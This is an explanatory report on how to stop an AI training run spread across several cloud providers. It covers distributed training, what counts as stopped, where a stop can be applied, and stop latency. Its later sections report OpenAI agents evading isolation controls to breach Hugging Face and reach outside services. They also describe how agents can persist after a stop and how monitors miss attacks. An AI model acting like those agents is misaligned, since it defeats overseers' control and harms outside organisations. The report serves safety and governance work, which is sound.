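# Emergency shutdown of AI training runs that span several cloud providers

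## How one training run is spread over several cloud providers

An emergency stop for an AI training run is an order to end all of the run's computation, wherever it takes place, and not to restart it without new permission. A training run is one job that adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), plus the machines, data feeds and test environments the job uses. A developer that owns the buildings, machines and software can carry out the order with its own staff, but one that rents from several cloud companies, or providers, cannot. Each provider can switch off only its site, which is the part of the run on its own machines. Most public debate on AI "kill switches" concerns models already in service. Stopping a model that is still in training is a different task, and it is difficult because of how a large run divides its work.

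### The training step

Training repeats a short cycle, the training step, many thousands of times. Software runs a batch of examples (for a language model, stretches of text) through the model and measures how far the predictions miss. This error is the loss. A second pass, backwards through the model, produces the gradient: for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version

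θ(new) = θ(old) − η · g

where θ stands for all the weights, g for the gradient and η for the size of the step.

Accelerators, the chips such as GPUs and TPUs that do this arithmetic, have to exchange results for two reasons. First, developers speed up training through data parallelism, in which each of n groups of accelerators gets a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Each group computes its own gradient, and all groups must then apply the average, g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n, to keep their copies identical. Second, a large model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so developers split it across several, which pass intermediate results to one another within every step.

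Some of this traffic is less sensitive to distance than the rest. According to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026), Meta keeps the exchanges that need the fastest links inside one zone of a building, places successive layers of the model in neighbouring zones, and sends only the exchange between model copies from building to building. This cross-building traffic is 11.3% of the total.

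In synchronous training, every worker waits at each step for the results of all the others. OpenAI, in an account of its supercomputer network, describes many GPUs working in lockstep on one model, so that a single network fault could previously force a restart from a saved copy. Synchronous training also needs very fast links. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that with a 671-billion-parameter model on home connections with 60 megabits per second of upload, one exchange between workers would take about eight days and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

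The saved copy, called a checkpoint, contains the weights, the optimizer state, the step count and the position in the training data. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and a run that resumed without them would train less stably for a while. Any site that trains a full copy of the model also holds the material for a restart, even if the developer's own storage is elsewhere. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how a machine joining that run, which the company Prime Intellect organised in 2024, copied the weights and optimizer state directly from a machine already training.

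### Training with few exchanges

Low-communication training lets sites work alone for many steps and combine their results only then. The line of work that most current systems build on began at Google DeepMind with Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*. Each of k sites starts a round with the same weights and takes H ordinary steps (the inner steps) on its own share of the data, without any contact. It then subtracts the weights it ended with from those it began with. The average of these differences,

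Δ = (1/k) · Σ (θ(start) − θᵢ(end)),

serves as a gradient for a second, outer optimizer, which updates the shared copy and sends it back to every site for the next round. With H set to 1 and the plainest inner optimizer, the method reduces to ordinary data parallelism.

In the main experiment, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model, synchronizing every 500 steps (H = 500). Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronous training with the same computation and data, and communication fell by a factor of 500. Lengthening the interval from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The models were small, with at most 400 million parameters, and the method becomes less efficient as the number of participants grows. Epoch AI estimates from later measurements that going from one node to eight is about equivalent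 to dividing the training computation by 1.5. The loss would be smaller with three sites.

DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest at the end of a round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that wait. A central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, collects pieces of the weights from whichever sites, or "learners", have reported, merges them and sends the result back. Each merge requires a minimum number of learners. In most experiments that minimum was one, with a short grace period for others to join. The weights were split into 24 fragments, and each fragment was synchronised every 24 steps, with two steps allowed for each exchange. The links therefore carried two fragments at a time instead of the whole model. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8 on a set of text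 benchmarks, against 70.1 for conventional training.

If a learner drops out, it gets zero weight in the merge and the others continue training. This makes the run resilient to failures but also harder to shut down. Checkpointing is more complicated too, because the learners have no common step at which to save the state of the whole run. The system instead uses a distributed snapshot algorithm to assemble a consistent checkpoint.

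### Which runs have crossed company boundaries

The governance paper *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two new patterns: large cloud companies that spread a run over their own widely separated clusters, and communities that train models over the internet. A run on several rented commercial clouds falls between the two, and there is much less public information about it than about either.

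Runs across several data centres of one company are routine at the largest scale. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building. Li and colleagues report that since Llama 4, Meta has run synchronous training jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings. Companies spread runs out mostly because power supply and grid limits keep single sites from growing further. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* also cites limits on cooling and floor space. Google has trained a smaller model over longer distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, but concludes that developers will probably build multi-gigawatt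 data centres before they try such a scheme.

No known public account describes a frontier run, meaning one at the scale of the leading models, that spanned several commercial clouds, though such a run may have happened without being published. OpenAI draws computing from Amazon's AWS, Microsoft and specialised GPU clouds, according to Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and the Rise of the Multi-Cloud AI Factory* (2026), but a developer with contracts at several clouds can keep each run inside one of them. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, advertises a product named SUNK that it says can schedule training jobs across clouds, but its description includes no example of a frontier run.

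The training runs known to have crossed company boundaries are the decentralised ones. INTELLECT-1 used machines from 30 independent contributors, some of them companies and some individuals, in up to eight data centres on three continents. Its organisers chose the participants, as did those of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter run on the Psyche network. Later runs did not select their participants. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model with contributors who needed no approval. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that opened pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, to anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs. At least 70 participants contributed over the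 run, though no more than 20 counted in any one round. In Pluralis-8B, described in *Agora* (Pluralis Research, 2026), each participant held only one slice of the model, and no party ever had all the weights.

| Run | Owners of the machines | Parameters | Machines | Time between exchanges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, since Llama 4 | one company, several buildings | not given | over 100,000 GPUs | every step | Li and colleagues |
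| Google's four-region run | one company | 12 billion | not given | not given | Douillard |
| INTELLECT-1 | 30 chosen contributors | 10 billion | up to 112 H100 GPUs | about 38 minutes (100 steps) | Jaghouar and colleagues |
| INTELLECT-2 | open to all | 32 billion | over 800 nodes | asynchronous | Epoch AI |
| Covenant-72B | open to all | 72 billion | up to 20 participants per round, at least 8 B200 GPUs each | 20 minutes (30 steps) | Lidin and colleagues |
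| Pluralis-8B | open to all | 8.6 billion | 330 nodes over 40 days | within every step, between slices | *Agora* |

Decentralised training runs are much smaller than those of the leading laboratories. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pretraining runs had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the computation used for the largest models. Covenant-72B, described in March 2026, falls within that range at roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The computation used in decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and at those rates decentralised runs would take about five and a half years to catch up. Prime Intellect, however, moved from decentralised training to a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, its next and larger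 project.

Large companies have shown that a single training run can use large numbers of accelerators at separate sites, and small groups have spread runs across hardware whose owners share no management. A frontier run on several commercial clouds would combine the two, and nothing in the published methods indicates a technical barrier to doing so.

### Who controls what

Two layers of software can end part of a run, and in a multi-cloud run different companies hold them.

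The developer controls the orchestrator, the software that starts, places, restarts and ends the parts of the run. Google's decoupled system uses Pathways, which allocates the machines and directs the flow of data between them. Prime Intellect's equivalent also determines which machines belong to the run. In INTELLECT-1, each machine sent a signal every two seconds, and the software removed a machine from the group if no signal arrived for six seconds. Removal stopped the machine from exchanging results with the others but did not cut its power, so a machine that had only lost its connection could keep computing.

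The provider runs the control plane, which is its own set of systems for creating, isolating and terminating rented machines, and it also controls the underlying network and electricity. All of these act on a machine regardless of the program it is running. Vendors use the term "control plane" loosely. CoreWeave calls SUNK a "unified control plane", but SUNK acts as an orchestrator, scheduling jobs across clouds, and nothing in the company's description suggests that it takes over the systems another cloud uses to create and terminate its machines.

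At Meta or Google, both layers belong to one company, so its management can resolve any conflict between them. Decentralised runs are at the other extreme. In Covenant-72B, a validator program scored the contributions and picked those that entered each round, while each participant kept full control of its own hardware. A run may also depend on outside companies that own none of its accelerators. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their contributions through storage at Cloudflare, and INTELLECT-1 sent its traffic through a private network from Tailscale.

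Some of the machines in a training run do not update the model's weights. In INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines used the model, often a version a few steps out of date, to generate attempts at tasks. This took about four times as much computation as the machines that updated the weights used. Training a model to use software tools also requires test environments, where its code runs and its commands take effect, and these are part of the run too.

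### The invented job

The following job is invented. It serves as the test case for everything that comes after.

A developer trains a model of one trillion parameters on 60,000 accelerators: 30,000 at provider A, 20,000 at provider B and 10,000 at provider C. Each site independently trains a full copy of the model, and the sites combine their results every 10 minutes. During training, the model uses software tools to run code and issue commands in test environments, which may run on ordinary processors outside the 60,000 accelerators. The developer's orchestrator can reach all three sites.

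A checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter. Two bytes store the weight in the low-precision format used for the arithmetic, and the other 12 store a more precise master copy and AdamW's two running averages, at four bytes each. A checkpoint for a trillion parameters is therefore 14 terabytes, not counting the outer optimizer's state. Even at C, the smallest site, each accelerator's share is only 1.4 gigabytes.

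The 10-minute interval is shorter than in INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B but achievable with known methods. INTELLECT-1 exchanged one byte per weight. At that precision, each site sends a terabyte per round, which requires about 13 gigabits per second if spread over the full 10 minutes. This is a few times the bandwidth available to Google's four-region run.

Each site can run without input from the others between two exchanges, and in that time the accelerators at A alone do 5,000 accelerator-hours of work. Provider A can shut down its own 30,000 machines through its control plane. It has no access to the 20,000 at B or the 10,000 at C, so even the largest of the three providers can shut down only half of the run.

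## What counts as a stopped training run

A training run spread across three cloud providers has not stopped if one provider shuts down its part and the run continues on the other two. It is less clear what all three would have to do for the run to count as stopped. An idle run can resume within seconds, and even a run that has lost all its machines can be restarted from a saved checkpoint.

### From slowed to erased

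The table lists six end states, ordered roughly by how much of the run is gone. The times are estimates for the invented job, because no public measurement is known for a run of its size.

| State | What still exists | Time to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed | everything, with training at a lower rate | none, since training never ceased |
| Paused in memory | weights, optimizer state and programs, all live on the accelerators | seconds |
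| Ended, checkpoint kept | stored checkpoints, rented machines, working accounts and keys | minutes |
| Ended, restart barred | stored checkpoints, but no valid account or key for training from them | minutes of work, once someone grants permission |
| Powered off | checkpoints on disk, nothing in memory | minutes to hours after power returns |
| Weights erased | code, data and logs | as long as the run had taken so far |

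A training run that has only been slowed does not count as stopped. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers of advanced AI to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, as Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Throttling may allow more time for an investigation, but a job running at a tenth of its speed still reaches the same weights in ten times the time. A fall in electricity use is also poor evidence that a run has stopped. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that saving a checkpoint can pause many GPUs at once, causing a short, deep dip in power and then a steep return.

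A single command can restart a paused run. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes software for adjusting a run while it is under way, with separate commands to pause, resume and terminate it, so anyone who can send the resume command can undo a pause.

Ending a run's programs but keeping a checkpoint leaves the run in the same state as an ordinary breakdown would. According to *Checkmate* (2025), every failure forces the entire training job to restart. Some developers automate the restart, and an orchestrator set up that way may treat a deliberate shutdown as a fault and move the work to other machines. Loading the job's 14-terabyte checkpoint would delay the restart by only 2 minutes and 20 seconds if the site's storage delivers 100 gigabytes per second.

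An emergency stop therefore has to reach at least the state in which restart is barred. The developer and providers cancel waiting work, disable schedules and revoke the credentials that would let any person or software start the job again. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon's cloud, tells companies to catalogue execution roles, API keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before an incident. A single forgotten service account with permission to start machines could restart the run.

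Powering the machines off destroys whatever was only in memory. *Checkmate* describes a system named Gemini that stores checkpoints in the memory of other machines in the same cluster, and a power cut across the cluster would wipe those. But data on disk survives, and the developer's credentials remain valid. If A, B and C all cut the power and nobody revokes those credentials, the orchestrator can start the job at a fourth provider.

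Erasure is complete only if it includes every copy of the weights, wherever it is stored. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small run on a rented machine, during which a second computer elsewhere fetched the newest checkpoint about every two hours. The final checkpoint reached that computer at 07:48, and by 07:51 the rented machine had terminated itself and disappeared from the provider's list. If someone had then asked the provider to erase the weights, it would have had nothing to erase, but the owner would still have had the model in an archive.

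### Pauses, withdrawals and moratoria

A planned pause can look the same as an emergency stop on the machines themselves. In a planned pause, the developer chooses when to stop, lets the current training step finish, saves a checkpoint, keeps its cloud accounts and restarts when it likes. An emergency stop may come at any moment, someone other than the developer may order it, and the developer cannot lift it alone.

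*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It deals mainly with halts that governments prepare in advance, but an appendix covers emergency shutdown, the capacity to shut down dangerous systems quickly and limit the harm. Its examples are a data centre running a rogue autonomous AI and an AI that an attacker is using for a large cyberattack. Neither example involves a model still in training.

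Withdrawing a deployed model ends inference, the use of existing weights to answer requests. Barnett and colleagues treat the capacities to restrict training, post-training (further training of an existing model) and inference as separate, and note that measures aimed at training matter less once a dangerous system exists. Much of the safety literature starts after the system has been created. *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who calls a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. He may well be right for one company's servers, but the cables in the invented job belong to three companies.

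An emergency stop ends one training run and leaves the developer's other runs alone, so it is far narrower than a moratorium. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the word Halt for a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI that lasts until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe. They expect a first pause of months to years, then a moratorium of years or longer. An emergency stop could belong to the stage they place before the pause, which they call acute risk mitigation, but it could also happen in a world that never adopts a moratorium.

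### Stop at once, or save first

Machine builders have a vocabulary for this choice. The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the actuators (the parts that produce movement) immediately. This is an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control, with the power on, and then removes the power.
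- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

According to *Stop Category*, a reference page by the sensor maker wenglor, categories 0 and 1 may be used to shut a machine down in an emergency, but category 2 may not. A run paused in memory is a category 2 stop, so the machinery rule would exclude it as an emergency measure because everything is still live. A related standard, ISO 13850, covers the design of emergency stops. Schneider Electric explains that the choice of category depends on a risk assessment of the machine.

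Both permitted categories have drawbacks. Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that in a category 0 stop each joint of a robot brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop the arm keeps to the path and loses power once it stands still. Similarly, a hard stop to a training run can interrupt a save and leave an incomplete checkpoint. Ordinary software practice prevents most of this problem. *CropCop* (2026), about a small plant-disease model trained in sessions of limited length, describes writing each checkpoint to a temporary file and replacing the old checkpoint only when the new one is complete. With that precaution, a hard stop loses only the work done since the last good save. If the invented job saves at every exchange, it can lose at most 10 minutes on 60,000 accelerators, or 10,000 accelerator-hours.

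That is expensive but bearable, which weakens the financial case for saving first. Preserving evidence is a better reason, since investigators may most want to see the last few minutes before the alarm. But the run stays live during the save, which takes perhaps two or three minutes at the storage speed assumed above. A save also depends on the run's own software. Universal Robots reserves category 0 stops for cases such as a fault in the safety-related parts of the control system, and a compromised orchestrator is a comparable fault. A stop that saves first therefore needs a deadline, after which the providers terminate the machines whether or not the checkpoint is complete.

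A shutdown can also use both kinds of stop. Adjusting weights affects nothing outside the run until someone uses the weights, but a model with tools can issue a command that reaches another company's computers within a second. So it makes sense to hard-stop the test environments immediately and give the accelerators a few minutes to save.

A hard stop can leave the data center's power on. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes a motor drive that performs a category 0 stop with its supply voltage still connected, using a safety function designed to prevent an unintended start. A cloud provider does something similar when it terminates a job's rented machines through its control plane and refuses to create new ones for that job.

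### The boundary of the run

An order to stop a training run needs a list of what the run contains. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that an agent, meaning a model that plans and acts through software tools, may already have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a task for later or launched a program that runs by itself. Stopping the agent stops none of these. Lu is writing about evaluation, in which testers examine a model's behaviour, but reinforcement learning also runs such agents during training, so the list must include whatever they have started.

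A workable rule is that something belongs to the run if it computes for the run or could start it again. The stop has to end the first kind of thing and lock the second. For the invented job the inventory would include:

- the accelerators at A, B and C, and any standby machines that the orchestrator holds ready to replace broken ones;
- the test environments, which may run under different accounts from the accelerators;
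- the agents at work in those environments, with everything they have delegated, scheduled or launched;
- the data pipelines that prepare batches for this run (the stored data can stay, and a pipeline that also feeds other jobs needs only to lose its connection to this one);
- queued jobs, timed tasks and automatic restart rules;
- every checkpoint, including copies outside the three sites.

Checkpoints are the easiest item to overlook, since a file does nothing until someone loads it. Three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) address them in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), their voluntary guidance on training and evaluation. It advises developers to map the ways an agent could persist, with particular attention to channels for copying model weights or running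 a model unmonitored.

Lu describes a worse possibility, that stopping an agent can start new work. A program may wait for a regular signal from the agent and begin a task when the signal stops. Lu proposes disabling that task before stopping the agent, which requires a complete record of what each agent has started and enough time to read it. A hard stop doesn't allow that time. The practical substitute is to stop everything on the inventory and cut the test environments' network connections simultaneously, then look for anything still running. Lu accepts a version of this when danger is immediate, saying that checking should follow the shutdown and not delay it.

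If the developer's records do not show which tasks an agent started, the providers have to end everything the agent could have reached, which may include other customers' or other teams' work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a concern from a workshop of more than 400 participants that isolating one host may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. If an agent has already changed a system at a fourth company, or sent data there, even a broad stop at A, B and C cannot undo it.

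### Three hard cases

Suppose first that training has ended at all three sites, but provider B is still using a checkpoint to answer requests. Whether the run has stopped depends on where the requests come from. If they come from the run's own test environments, as when a model generates attempts for reinforcement learning, the run is still going at B. If they come from customers, the run has stopped, but a deployed model remains and withdrawing it requires a separate order. The copy at B still belongs on the inventory. It probably contains only the low-precision weights, 2 of the checkpoint's 14 terabytes, but a developer could resume training from it, though training would be less stable at first.

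In another version, the weights are frozen and the tool-using agents keep running. The run has not stopped, because its agents are still computing, but a monitor that watches only for changes in the weights would report that it had. This mistake is easy to make with reinforcement learning software, which generates attempts and trains the model on separate machines. *Miles v0.1* (2026), about one such system, describes three ways to handle requests in progress when new weights arrive: abort them, let them continue, or roll them back and resume them with the new weights. When one optional component is on, the software will not start a run in abort mode, because that component cannot handle an interruption partway through an agent's task.

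Events in July 2026 show that agents can do damage by using tools even when their model's weights are frozen. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recounts how OpenAI's agents, in internal security tests, got around the controls meant to isolate them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. About 700 agents took part. The article recommends a "stand-down drill", a test that agents told to stop have lost their access and are doing nothing, and recommends running it on agents working as a team.

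If a job ends on every provider and then resumes under another name and account, it is the same run and the stop has failed. A developer can change names and accounts in minutes, so a run has to be identified by its weights. Any job that starts from one of the run's checkpoints continues the run, even if the developer has altered the job. *Interactive Training* includes a command that loads a checkpoint and branches off from it, and a branch with new data or a different step size keeps everything the model had learned up to that checkpoint.

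A job that starts again from random weights is a new run under this rule, even if it uses the same code and data. An emergency stop does not forbid it, though a moratorium would. Distillation, in which a developer trains a fresh model on the outputs of an old one, is harder to classify because it transfers no weights but can transfer much of the old model's ability. An order meant to bar distillation should name it.

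### Keeping or destroying the weights

An emergency stop leaves the checkpoints in place, and people disagree about how long to keep them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to preserve weights, intermediate checkpoints, environments and logs to the extent an investigation needs them.

Investigators have a technical reason to want the exact weights. ExecutiveGov notes that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Without the model that caused it, reproduction is nearly impossible. Recovery also depends on stored weights. According to National Law Review's summary, the guidance tells developers to rebuild from verified baselines and confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions. It also asks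 for recovery procedures that do not reinforce the behaviour behind the incident or make it harder to detect next time. To follow this advice, a developer needs a checkpoint from before the trouble began and the suspect one for comparison.

The argument against keeping the weights is that a thief could misuse them or an impatient owner could resume training. Barnett and colleagues warn that once powerful weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very challenging. They rate the security of model weights as only moderately ready, with significant effort still to come. A developer under commercial pressure would not even need to steal the weights, and could quietly continue the run with a checkpoint and a rented cluster. Barnett and colleagues propose better security as the answer and do not call for erasure. They also say that a halt should be reversible once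 safety is assured. The argument for destroying weights is an inference from their concerns, and no published case for doing so routinely is known.

Erasure also works badly as an emergency measure. The hypothetical job has full copies of the model at three companies and perhaps others elsewhere. An order that misses one copy destroys most of the evidence and still leaves a way to restart. Erasure would also make a false stop far worse. The victim of a forged order that only halts the run loses time and some computation, but a forger who could order erasure could destroy the weights of any laboratory in the world.

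The stop should lock the weights, and people who have seen the evidence should decide later whether to destroy them. The developer and providers can still reduce the number of copies while the weights are locked. Because the sites' weights diverge between exchanges, an accurate record of the moment of the stop requires one checkpoint from each site, 42 terabytes in all, plus an older one from before the incident. Someone other than the developer could hold the keys to those encrypted files while the providers delete the working copies. A copy that nobody has listed remains a danger whether the weights are locked or destroyed.

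## Where a stop can be applied and how long it takes

Locking the weights comes after stopping the machines from computing. People can stop the machines at several points between the developer's own software and the building's power supply. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls these points intervention levels. They range from hardware and physical infrastructure to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. Each level has an intervention owner, who has the technical control to carry out a shutdown order, and a choice of intervention actions, some narrowly targeted and others broad.

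Someone could intervene in the invented job at six layers. The table lists them from narrowest to bluntest, with an approximate match to CSET's levels.

| Layer | CSET level | Who can operate it | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | software | the developer | nobody |
| Provider control plane | infrastructure, reached through software | each provider at its own site, and the developer for machines it rents | nobody, if the list of machines is right |
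| Credentials | software | the developer and each provider | the developer's other jobs, if they share accounts |
| Network | communications | each provider, and the developer inside its rented network | anything from nobody to everyone behind the same gateway |
| Server or chip | physical infrastructure | each provider | usually nobody, since customers tend to rent large accelerator servers whole |
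| Building power | physical infrastructure | the provider or its landlord | every customer in the building |

### From the orchestrator to the main breaker

The orchestrator ends only this job's programs, and one command from the developer reaches all three sites. The programs usually get some notice. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source orchestrator, signals a program to exit and by default kills it if it is still running 30 seconds later. But the command passes through the run's own software, which may be the part that has failed or that an agent has compromised. Barnett and colleagues rate software controls on AI computing as low in technological readiness and warn that they may be easier to subvert than other methods.

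ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI has built to apply a stop between a job and the model it uses. A job first registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case (a reasoned argument that the work is safe to run) and issues an identifier. The job attaches this identifier to each request it sends to the model. Before answering, the inference engine, which runs the model on GPUs, checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped, and the engine rejects further requests.

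OpenAI says its Control Room system takes at most 35 seconds to halt all progress after a stop instruction, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The delay occurs because the system stores permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests, so an engine can act for a short time on an approval that is no longer valid. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again. OpenAI also checks constantly for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

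Control Room blocks the model's output but leaves the job's code running. A program that an agent had already launched in a test environment could presumably keep running too. Pretraining on fixed text doesn't use an inference engine, so it would need a different switch. In the invented job, the engines at A, B and C would all have to query the same service across three companies' networks.

A provider's control plane can terminate the rented machines from outside the job, at the request of the provider or of the developer through its own account. With eight accelerators to a machine, the invented job occupies 3,750 machines at A, 2,500 at B and 1,250 at C. Providers do not appear to have published how long it takes to terminate that many accelerator machines at once. Bulk requests can also partly fail. According to Amazon's documentation, if one machine in a bulk request has termination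 protection, a setting that guards against accidental deletion, every machine in that request in the same availability zone (a group of data centres) stays on. An emergency procedure has to remove the protection first, or someone has to check the result and resend the request.

Revoking credentials prevents the developer's software from restarting the job, renting more machines or reading stored checkpoints. It doesn't stop computation already under way, because a program with the weights in memory doesn't need credentials to continue. Revocation can also be slow. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a change in permissions typically takes about two minutes to apply and may take seven or more. On Amazon's cloud, a temporary credential can last up to 12 hours unless an administrator adds a rule refusing all sessions opened before a given time. If someone revokes the right to write to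 storage before the final save is complete, the save fails.

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a credential-based stop for deployed agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. Revoking a whole account can be a blunt stop, because it ends every project if the developer runs all its research under that account.

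Network isolation can protect outsiders before the computation ends, because an agent without a connection can't reach another company's machines even if it keeps computing. Feldgoise and colleagues describe actions ranging from temporarily blocking a single internet address to severing the connections between many. On Amazon's cloud, removing a rule from a security group, the usual firewall around a machine, may leave existing connections open until they time out. In its documentation, Amazon recommends a separate control, the network access control list, for traffic that has to end immediately.

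The effect on training depends on which link the provider cuts. Accelerators inside a site wait for one another at every step, so cutting the site's internal network stalls training there almost at once. Cutting the links between sites A, B and C disrupts training much less, because each site can continue alone.

A stop can also be applied at the servers, one level below the network. Most data-centre servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that can switch off the main machine even if its operating system no longer responds. The provider can send this command to many servers at once, and each loses power within seconds. Barnett and colleagues give data-centre controls, including kill switches for chips, a high readiness rating, which means they see no technological hurdle. They give controls built into the chip itself a low rating. Axios describes a 2024 proposal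 from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would run only with valid authorisation. The Indian Express (2026) reports that redesigning chips in this way could take years because the changes must not reduce performance.

Cutting power to the building is the least selective measure. The operator can open the main breakers in seconds, but if only the grid supply is cut, batteries and generators take over. A successful cut also stops every other customer's work in the building, and can take down the storage and logging systems that investigators would want. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system confined to data centres. For one that has spread across personal computers, they suggest further research into options such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid, but they are unsure whether any such approach is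 feasible.

Feldgoise and colleagues recommend choosing the least disruptive mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that will halt the incident. To do this, responders need to know where the incident originates, who owns the mechanism, how to reach that owner and how to verify the result. A developer that hasn't worked these out beforehand will spend the first part of the emergency doing so.

### The parts of the delay

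Stop latency runs from the first sign of danger until the last site has ceased computing. Five activities fill that time, and one more follows it:

- Detection lasts until a person or a program raises an alarm.
- Decision lasts until someone, or an automatic rule, orders the stop.
- Authentication lasts until the recipient is satisfied that the order is genuine.
- Delivery lasts until the order reaches the systems that will carry it out.
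- Execution lasts until the computation has ended.
- Confirmation lasts until the people who gave the order know that it has ended.

Detection and decision happen once for the whole run. Authentication, delivery and execution happen at each site separately and in parallel, so

L = D + Q + max(aᵢ + dᵢ + eᵢ)

where L is the stop latency, D the time for detection, Q the time for decision, and aᵢ, dᵢ and eᵢ the times for authentication, delivery and execution at site i. Because of the maximum, the slowest site sets the total, and a minute saved at a faster site gains nothing.

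Confirming that a stop worked adds nothing to L, since the computing has already ended. But if the stop failed, the run continues until someone notices and tries again, and L includes that whole interval as well as the second attempt.

Detection has become more elaborate since the incidents of July 2026. OpenAI now first uses classifiers to inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions. The company previously monitored its frontier training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools.

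A monitor can also miss the danger. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks designed for the test, running each one ten times, according to Axios. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. Even a very fast shutdown would not have helped with those 20, because the monitoring would never have triggered it.

Deciding to stop a run can take longer than all the technical steps together. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. This rule makes stopping the default when the evidence is unclear, but it also lets a dangerous job run for up to half an hour after the page. OpenAI gives fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues as its eventual goal.

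### Eight days in July, two and a half hours in September

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 provide real timings. In one, agents broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July while looking for solutions to their test tasks. This intrusion shows how long detection can take, but it shows little about how to end a training run because it happened during an evaluation.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was also affected, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July a security alert inside OpenAI set off an investigation, and staff began stopping the evaluation runs. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help revoke some credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident.

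Eight days passed between the start of the intrusion and the alert that led to the stop. The delay is much longer if counted from the first sign of danger in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent gain forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not realize the significance of this. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

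The September incident occurred during training and was detected far more quickly. On 20 September, an agent that was meant to have no live internet access found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. This was the first such access OpenAI had reported since announcing stronger security on 18 August (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

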